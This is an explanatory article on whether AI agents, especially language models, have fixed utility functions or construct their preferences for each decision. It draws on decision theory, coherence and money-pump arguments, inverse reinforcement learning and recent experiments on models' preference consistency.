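# Do AI agents have stable utility functions, or are their preferences constructed in each decision?

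## Preferences, utility functions and what it means for them to be stable

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to predict what people will choose and sometimes to advise them. Recently, researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

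People have long disagreed about what the numbers in a utility function represent. On the fixed-utility view, an agent has one utility function before anyone asks it anything, and questions measure that function with some error. On the constructive view, the agent builds its utilities and probabilities while it analyses a particular decision, so the questions partly shape the answers. Both sides use the same terms from decision theory.

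### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. A preference relation consists of all these comparisons over a given set of options.

Decision theorists usually require the record to be transitive and complete. It is transitive if, whenever the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. It is complete if the agent leaves no pair of options unranked.

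The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already lost.

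Completeness is harder to defend, because people often have no view about a pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways this can happen. A person may already have a full ranking that she could discover by reflection. Several rankings may be open to her, with nothing yet settling which one she will arrive at. Or the options may differ so much in kind that no amount of thought will rank them. Much of the dispute between the fixed-utility and constructive views is about how often real agents are in the first situation and how often they are in the second.

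If a preference relation over a finite list of options is complete and transitive, some utility function represents it. The function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking of three options as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

To learn more from utility numbers, we need lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. A year aboard without storm damage has utility 200, a year aboard with damage has utility 20, and staying at home has utility 100. If there is a 50% chance of storm damage, living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20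 = 110. She chooses the boat because 110 is higher than the 100 she would get from staying at home.

The table shows what happens to this decision when the numbers change in different ways.

| Version of the utilities | Boat, no damage | Boat, damage | Home | Expected utility of boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 20 | 100 | 110 |
| Add 100 to each | 300 | 120 | 200 | 210 |
| Halve each | 100 | 10 | 50 | 55 |
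| Take square roots | 14.1 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.3 |

Adding a constant to the utilities or changing their unit doesn't affect the decision. Taking square roots reverses it, since 9.3 is less than 10, even though the three outcomes stay in the same order. Utilities that predict choices between lotteries must therefore be cardinal, which means that the sizes of their differences matter and only the zero and unit can be chosen freely. If the expected value of U represents the agent's preferences over lotteries, so does that of aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function works.

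The ratio of two utilities therefore means nothing. In the original version, an undamaged year on the boat has twice the utility of staying at home, but after adding 100 it has only one and a half times as much. Ratios of differences don't change. In the original version, the gap between home and a damaged boat is 80 and the gap between an undamaged and a damaged boat is 180. The ratio of these gaps is 4/9 in each of the first three rows, and it is the chance of a seaworthy boat at which she would be indifferent between going and staying. The square-root numbers describe a more cautious person, who wants a chance of about 57% before she will go.

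Cardinal utility may not measure how much an agent values things. Suppose someone takes £50 for certain over an even chance of £100 or nothing. Her utility function must then rise more over the first £50 than over the second. She may value the second £50 less, or she may dislike taking risks. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, reports an objection by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that the utility function mixes the two. Bradley thinks nobody has fully separated them.

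### The two representation theorems

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing some utility function. Most of the later argument relies on two of these theorems.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their utility theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Besides completeness and transitivity, it assumes that no outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however small its probability. It also assumes independence: an agent indifferent between two lotteries stays indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. An agent that meets these conditions has a cardinal utility function and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that an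 observer can therefore work out the whole function from pairwise preferences, even if the agent cannot access it by introspection.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not require known probabilities. In his standard example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The example has states of the world (good egg, rotten egg), outcomes (a six-egg omelet, a ruined one) and acts, which Savage defines as functions from states to outcomes. The theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts alone.

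The probabilities come from the agent's choices between bets. If the agent would rather receive a prize when event A happens than receive the same prize when event B happens, it treats A as more probable than B. Savage's axioms make these comparisons consistent. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, which requires the agent to ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome when choosing between them. If the agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function fits the comparisons, together with a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

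Savage's agent needs a very large number of preferences, because it has to rank every possible act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. These include acts that produce the same outcome in every state. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, asked what it could mean to choose an act that guarantees a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. He could not imagine any behaviour that would show someone had chosen it.

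Suppes also separated axioms about rationality from axioms about structure, which only make the set of options or states rich enough for the proof. Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states, and Suppes's own alternative requires infinitely many decisions. Suppes considered a bread distributor with only three options, 700, 800 or 900 loaves, and concluded that the theory does not apply to him, rather than that he is irrational for having too few options. The statistician Glenn Shafer later criticized Savage for requiring people to have so many preferences already formed.

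### Describing choices and causing them

If an agent's choices fit a utility function, the function may only summarize those choices, as a curve summarizes points on a graph, or it may describe an internal state that causes them. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these the behaviouristic and mentalistic interpretations. He thinks the mentalistic one is better for describing how agents behave, but the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they should behave.

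The theorems alone show only that a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. Bradley says the existence of such a function neither explains nor justifies those preferences. Showing that the agent has a real utility function inside it takes further argument, which defenders of the fixed-utility view have tried to supply.

Thoma uses "constructivist" for the position that utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. That is a claim about what utility numbers are, whereas the constructive view in the present dispute is about when preferences form. Someone could accept Thoma's constructivism and still think that the preferences being represented were settled years ago.

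Evidence for the causal reading is mostly indirect in people, but researchers can intervene on a language model whose internals are open. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to carry out, using a pool of 6,000 tasks, and fitted a utility to each task. They then looked for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that predicted those utilities. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87.

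To test whether the direction affects choices as well as predicting them, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the range of strengths they tried, the chance that the model chose a given task went from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. So in this model, something that tracks the fitted utilities can also change which task it chooses. But this doesn't show that the model has one fixed utility function, because when they told it to play an evil character, the same direction scored harmful tasks above benign ones, the reverse of the default.

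### How a language model makes a choice

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To have it choose between two options, researchers label them A and B in the prompt and ask for a letter. For example, one prompt in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offers a choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

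The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here x is the prompt, u_i(x) is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. If A has a logit of 2, B has a logit of 1, and every other token has negligible probability, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of A approaches 100%.

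Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure is mathematically the same as a random utility model, in which each option has a systematic utility plus random noise and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. The logit is the systematic utility, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. Economists studying people have to infer the systematic part from many choices. Researchers can read it directly from an open model, but for a closed one they have to estimate it by asking the same question many times.

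Language models do not have utility functions by design, at least in any sense that matters here. The logit belongs to the label "A" in one particular prompt, and the formula does not require the safer portfolio to get the same score when the wording changes or when it is option B. Buchanan and Foster treat the axioms of rational choice as conditions to test because the architecture does not guarantee them.

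Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 768 tokens of reasoning before the model had to choose A or B. The model samples each of these tokens, and the logits for later tokens depend on them. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different arguments and different logits for the final letter. The gap between the logits for A and B in a single run depends on the reasoning in that run, so repeated runs are needed to measure how the model tends to choose.

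### Four things "stable" can mean

Researchers who call a model's preferences stable, or unstable, are often testing different things.

The most basic test is coherence, which means that the choices fit one ranking. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks, required them to start on whichever they chose, and estimated how often three options form a cycle like the stamp collector's. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. A model with few cycles may still use more than one ranking, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than a single one. Coherence is also weak evidence for the fixed-utility view, because a model that constructed its preferences anew for every prompt could also be coherent if it used the same method each time.

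A stricter test is whether equivalent questions get the same answer. This is called procedure invariance when the questions are different ways of eliciting the same preference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about an item with their answers to questions about pairs of offers, where each offer is an item with a listed price. A single utility function should account for both sets of answers. Across six models and examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, the answers were repeatedly inconsistent, mostly between the two types of question.

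A model's preferences may also depend on the deployment context, meaning the task it is performing when it makes the choice. A ranking might hold up under every rewording of a bare question and still change when the model chooses while writing a news article or a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order of outcomes mostly survived such changes, but exchange rates, the amounts of one good that the fitted utilities treat as equal to a given amount of another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Ordinal claims about these models (which outcomes they prefer) may therefore be safe even when cardinal claims (by how much) are not.

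Finally, a ranking may or may not guide anything else the agent does. People who worry about what AI systems value are usually concerned with whether it does, because a preference that appears only in answers to A-or-B questions poses little danger.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested had almost perfectly transitive rankings of portfolios, but moving an option within the menu could change the value a model gave it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found a wider gap between tests. In seven models, a single ranking fitted for each subject area predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the same models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Pieces written for an outcome the model ranked high beat pieces written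 for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The reverse is true of the stamp collector, whose preferences fit no ranking but drive every trade she makes.

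## The view that an agent's utility function is fixed and can be discovered

The fixed-utility view combines three claims. Before anyone asks, the agent already has a complete ranking of the options, which some utility function represents. That function stays the same when someone changes the wording of a question, the other options on the menu or the method of asking. And the agent's answers follow the function closely enough for a careful observer to recover it. If an observer uses method m to ask how much the agent values option x, then on this view

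$$\text{answer} = u(x) + b_m + \varepsilon$$

where u(x) is the utility of x, b_m is a bias that method m always adds, and ε is random noise that averages out to zero. The important feature of the formula is that u does not depend on m. Nobody has to claim that u lasts a lifetime, only that it stays constant over the period of questioning.

Economists have defended the view both as a useful assumption and as a prediction about experienced people. AI safety researchers instead argue from what happens to agents with inconsistent utilities.

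### Stable tastes as a working assumption

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to look for a change in prices or incomes and never to explain it by a change in tastes.

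The economist Alfred Marshall noted that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker argue instead that people want music appreciation rather than concerts as such, and that they produce it from listening time and the skill they have built up by listening before. Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. The experienced listener needs half as much time for each unit and so consumes more appreciation, even though both have the same utility function.

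They explain heroin addiction in a similar way. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user who insists on roughly the same amount of euphoria takes more and more heroin. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that the same tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmful good only slightly but reduce the use of a good like music a lot.

Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, defends rational choice theory on similar grounds. Direct tests can reject the theory, but economists keep it because no rival accomplishes as much. They have used it to build successful models of bidding and speculation and to design new institutions.

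This is a good reason for economists to assume stable tastes, but it's weak evidence that a person has a stable utility function that questions could uncover. In the music example, the function that stays constant is over units of appreciation, which nobody can observe. If the listener is asked each year what a concert ticket is worth to her, her answer will change. The explanation also relies on skills that build up over months or years, so it can't account for someone who reverses their ranking of two options within five minutes because the question was worded differently.

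### Preferences that practice brings to light

Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which experiments can test more directly, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that everyone has coherent preferences, but unfamiliar tasks bring out biases that hide them. On this view, people with enough practice and enough at stake make considered choices that reflect these underlying preferences. Violations of expected utility theory should therefore fade as people gain experience.

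Sugden, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer tested this hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Participants repeated tasks with real incentives, sometimes in a market, and the violations often persisted. This is evidence against the hypothesis as a general rule, though practice may still work for some tasks. Even when practice makes someone's choices coherent, it may not have revealed preferences she already had. A trader who has learnt to price lotteries by multiplying probabilities by prizes may be consistent just because she follows that rule.

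The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's division of work, in which economics explains rational choices and psychology explains the exceptions. Sugden reports that Kahneman compared choice with eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that the visual system uses blur as a cue for distance, and it uses the same cue when it judges distances correctly. Kahneman thought a theory of choice should likewise explain accurate and mistaken choices with the same mechanisms.

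Yet Kahneman didn't give up the idea of true preferences altogether. In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman discussed whether people would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. He had noticed informally that people who refused in the lost-ticket case often changed their minds after hearing the lost-cash case, while people who heard the cases in the opposite order stuck with buying. He took this to mean that they saw the lost-cash answer as closer to what they really wanted.

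Kahneman had also seen people fail to resolve conflicts between their answers. Some people answered inconsistently about a policy when one question described it in lives saved and another in lives lost. When faced with the inconsistency, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt more like their own. If Kahneman is right, the fixed-utility view may hold for some of a person's choices and fail for others. Sugden doubts that the choices for which it holds are common.

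### The argument from exploitation

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if an agent's choices don't fit consistent utilities, some series of trades will leave it with less of what it wants than it could have had. A sufficiently capable agent won't make trades like that, or at least none that people could spot, so it will look to us as if it has consistent utilities.

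Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Value of an orange that would justify the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | At least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | At most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | At most 3 apples |

She ends up with the orange she started with and three fewer apples. An orange can't be worth both at least 4 apples and at most 2 to her, so no consistent utilities explain what she did.

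She would not have lost apples this way if her value for an orange had been fixed. If she always values an orange at p apples and accepts only trades that are worth it to her, the total value of her fruit, apples + p × oranges, never falls. She therefore cannot finish with the same number of oranges and fewer apples. If p were 2.5, she would have refused the first two trades, accepted the third and finished with 11 apples.

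Yudkowsky extends the argument to risky choices with a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for expected utility theory. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let $0 have utility 0 and $1 million have utility 1. The first preference requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the second requires it to be above 0.5/0.45, which is the same number.

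To exploit someone with both preferences, you toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether she gets a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, her options are therefore a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers the gamble on $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

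This only works on someone who doesn't think ahead. If she knows that she will move the switch back after tails, the first penny buys her nothing, so she can keep it. She could also decide in advance to leave the switch on the gamble and stick to that. Either way, she keeps her unusual preferences and avoids the loss.

Whether capable agents avoid visible losses is partly an empirical question. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, which fits the argument. Yudkowsky allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thinks people may not be able to see a very powerful AI's remaining lapses. Researchers can still see many inconsistencies in current models' answers.

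Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish the fixed-utility view. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument doesn't show the administrator has any such number in mind.

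It also doesn't show that the agent's utilities stay fixed. If Alice came to like oranges less after her first trade, each trade was good by her standards at the time. She had a reason to keep her values constant, since she lost three apples by changing them, but that doesn't guarantee that she did.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first premise. People often attribute it to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks choosing a strategy worse for it than some alternative. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and don't involve losing trades. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets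 that guarantee a loss, constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding worse strategies with maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

The main problem for this view is completeness. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference even with the extra dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function represents its preferences.

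A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

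Thornley proves that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. So an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without having a utility function.

In the comments on the post, a critic replied with a small theorem. If an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every move from one possible world to another, and no cycle of moves makes it lose money overall, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility theory requires more than that. The critic conceded that there are no coherence theorems by Thornley's definition, but thought the definition was odd. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about words, and Thornley's substantive point that an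 agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences still stands.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule may swap the album for the egg when offered only that choice, but refuse the same swap after giving up the egg and the dollar. A researcher who assumes a complete ranking will record the change as noise. A forced choice between two options can't reveal the gap either, because the agent has to name one of them. The researcher would have to make one option slightly better and see whether the choice changes.

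### What counts as an outcome

The exploitation argument also holds only if we know what the agent cares about. Alice loses because she wants fruit. If she had wanted the experience of making exactly those three trades instead, she would have gotten what she wanted.

Shah generalizes this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, U(h, a) is 1 if the agent does a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes U whatever it does. This is true of the stamp collector who pays to go round in a circle, and also of a robot that only twitches. When outcomes are described this finely, it is trivially true that an agent maximizes some utility function.

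In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also grants that any observable behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility. In its example, a customer has paid to end up back home, and the airline tells them they have been money-pumped, but the customer isn't worried. AI Impacts argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals, though it doesn't guarantee they have any.

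The way people train AI agents might supply the missing premise. If developers reward an agent for results, training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources only to return the agent to where it started. This seems to me the most promising reply, but it depends on facts about training.

 

### Whether the numbers describe the agent

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that even if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, over outcomes that everyone accepts, the resulting utilities may not be the agent's own. Similarly, a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one.

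Their fuller example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out maximizing expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behaviour, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

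We could define utility as whatever number fits an agent's choices, but Meacham and Weisberg think this makes utility uninteresting. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could fit these choices by adding a special love of grocery bargains to their utility function. If we do that for every impulse and habit, utility becomes whatever is left of preference once we take out belief, and nobody can ever fail to maximize it.

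Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat beliefs and desires as ordinary subjects for psychological research. For language models, that research can include experiments on the model's internals, such as the one by Gilg and colleagues.

### When value depends on the state of the world

Choices between bets also fail to separate what an agent believes from what it values. Savage's method for separating them requires each consequence to be equally desirable in every state of the world, as Bradley explains, and this requirement often isn't met.

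Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving £100 if she is ill next year and £100 if she is healthy. If she values the money equally in both cases, as Savage assumes, she thinks illness has a probability of 50%. But she would make the same choices if she thought the probability was 20% and valued the money four times as much when ill, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

In general, her choices depend only on the product of the probability of a state, P(s), and the utility of the consequence in that state, u(x, s). Replace P with any other probabilities Q that give every state a positive chance, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

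$$u'(x,s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x,s)$$

The products stay the same, and so do all her choices. Comparing the bet with a coin toss won't help. If £100 is worth 4 to her when she is ill and 1 when she is healthy, then £100 on heads is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.8, the same as the bet on illness. She still appears to think that illness has a probability of 50%.

We could count "£100 while ill" and "£100 while healthy" as different outcomes. But Savage's theorem would then require her to rank an act that gives her "£100 while ill" in a state where she is healthy, and Suppes's objection about the omelet would apply. It is more practical to get other evidence about her beliefs, for instance by asking her how likely she thinks illness is. We would then have to trust her statements as well as her choices.

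### Methods for measuring a fixed utility function

If an agent does have a fixed utility function, several methods can measure it. The standard gamble is the most direct. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between an outcome x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Expected utility theory implies that

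$$u(x) = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A patient has constant knee pain, and a surgeon offers an operation that will either cure her or leave her unable to walk. She accepts if the chance of a cure is 90% and refuses if it is 60%. Further questions within that range show that she is indifferent at 75%. If a cure has a utility of 1 and being unable to walk has a utility of 0, living with the pain has a utility of 0.75.

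A second gamble can check the result. Suppose similar questions gave walking with a stick a utility of 0.4, and another operation will either cure her or leave her walking with a stick. If the chance of a cure is q, the operation has an expected utility of q + 0.4(1 − q). This equals 0.75 when q is about 58%. If she requires a 70% chance, her answer implies that living with the pain has a utility of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82 rather than 0.75.

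The certainty equivalent method holds a lottery fixed and varies the certain sum offered in its place. An experimenter might ask someone for the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of an even chance of £100 or nothing. If she says £40, and we set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, then u(£40) = 0.5. If she values an even chance of £40 or nothing at £15, then u(£15) = 0.25. Further questions fill in the rest of her utility curve.

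The usual way to measure an agent's probability for an event is to ask for the price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. If small amounts of money are worth roughly the same to the agent in every state, the price equals its probability. Yudkowsky shows how inconsistent prices guarantee a loss. Someone prices a $1 ticket on event Q at $0.60, a $1 ticket on R that refunds the price if Q doesn't happen at $0.70, and a $1 ticket on both events at $0.20. To be consistent with the first two prices, the third should be $0.42 (0.6 × 0.7). A trader who sells this person ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third from them makes $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does.

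People may also misstate their prices in the hope of a better deal. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the temptation. The owner of an object names the lowest price r she will accept, and a random device then draws an offer. She sells at the offered price if it is at least r, and otherwise keeps the object. Suppose it is worth £6 to her. If she names £8, she may miss an offer of £7. If she names £4, she may have to sell for £5. Writing v for the object's value to her and f for the density of the offers, the effect of raising r on her expected payoff is

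$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\text{payoff} = (v-r)\,f(r)$$

which is positive while r is below v and negative above it, so she does best by naming v.

If the object is a lottery, the procedure's random offer adds another layer of chance, and honesty is sure to be best only for someone who satisfies the independence axiom, which people violate in the Allais paradox. The procedure also requires that the agent want the payoff. It is doubtful that language models do, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they ranked high.

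### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works from observed behaviour instead of questions. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the method looks for a reward function that would explain what the agent did. Early versions looked for the one under which the agent's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent is noisily rational:

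$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably it picks the better action. The formula has the same form as the softmax rule for choosing tokens, with β in place of 1/τ. If β is 1 and an agent picks one of two actions three times out of four, the Q values of the two actions differ by ln 3, or about 1.1.

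Inferring rewards from choices works if mistakes are random. Someone who means to save but spends her wages every payday makes the same mistake each time, and after fifty paydays a model that assumes random mistakes will assign a probability close to 1 to her preferring to spend. Researchers can add particular biases to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and estimate them together with the rewards.

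Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't tell us which biases to include in a model of an agent. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Consider someone who always chooses tea over coffee. She may like tea and choose well, like coffee and always choose what she likes less, or care about neither and drink tea out of habit. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour we see. More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

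Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also fails to reveal what she wants, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A realistic account has to describe both what she wants and how her biases distort her choices. An account on which she wants exactly what she does is simpler, because it needs little more than a list of her behaviour. Any realistic account is also about as simple as one that predicts the same behaviour but reverses the rewards and has a planner that seeks the lowest reward. These results are partly informal, and they depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

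Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't infer an agent's preferences from its behavior without assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation. People share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A defender of the fixed-utility view can accept the need for such assumptions and say that every measurement relies on assumptions about the instrument.

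### Why conflicting answers count as error

Those assumptions matter when answers conflict. The patient's answers to the two gambles imply utilities of 0.75 and 0.82 for living with knee pain. If she has only one utility function, at least one answer must be wrong, and the difference must come from bias in the method or from noise.

Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average of sixteen independent answers has a standard error of 0.02. If the two methods' averages still differ by 0.07 after many repetitions, the methods probably have different biases. A researcher can then try to correct for them. For example, if the patient treats a stated 75% chance as if it were 65%, the first gamble puts the utility of living with the pain at 0.65. Alternatively, the researcher can average over several methods and hope that their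 biases cancel. For example, if a language model tends to favour one of the labels A and B, the researcher can average its answers over both ways of assigning the labels.

Two answers can be averaged whether or not the patient had a fixed utility. If she worked out what the pain meant to her separately for each operation, then 0.785 is the midpoint of two valuations and may not match anything she ever thought. To show that the average measures a fixed utility, a researcher would have to estimate the biases from one set of questions, then use those estimates and a single utility function to predict her answers to a new set.

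## The view that utilities and probabilities are constructed for each decision

The patient with knee pain may never have compared the pain with losing the ability to walk until her surgeon asked. On the constructive view, her answer draws on the values she already has and whatever the question brings to mind. If v stands for the values she brings, d for the description of the decision and m for the method of asking, then

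$$\text{answer} = c(v, d, m) + \varepsilon$$

where c is the process of construction and ε is again noise. She has no prior utility for the answer to depart from, so "bias" is the wrong word for the effect of m. She can still answer badly, for instance by misreading the question or forgetting something she cares about.

Glenn Shafer developed this view in the 1980s, first for probabilities and then for whole decisions.

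### Why Shafer rejects Savage's axioms as norms

Savage believed that a rational person's preferences should satisfy his axioms, so he concluded from his theorem that people ought to maximize expected utility. Psychologists later found that people often violate the axioms, but Savage's defenders thought this didn't show that the axioms were wrong, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic don't show that arithmetic is wrong.

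Shafer replied in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that Savage's argument itself relies on assumptions about people, and that research has refuted them. Savage's first axiom, for example, requires a person to have ranked every possible act, and most of the other axioms constrain how the parts of this ranking fit together. Adding up a column of figures wrongly is a mistake because the figures already have a sum, but a person who hasn't ranked most of the acts has no ranking to get wrong.

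Savage's response to the Allais paradox is consistent with both views. When he first met the paradox, he gave the usual inconsistent pair of answers. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, saw that the two gambles in each pair differed on only eleven of the tickets, and reversed one of his choices. He thought he had corrected an error. On the constructive view, he had found a new argument and used it to form a preference.

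### Comparing a decision to a game of chance

Shafer would keep expected utility, but he thinks an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to one faced by a gambler in a pure game of chance, who knows every possible result, the chance of each and what each one pays. Someone who gives a new café a 40% chance of success and calculates its expected utility is arguing that she should treat the café like a lottery ticket that wins 40% of the time.

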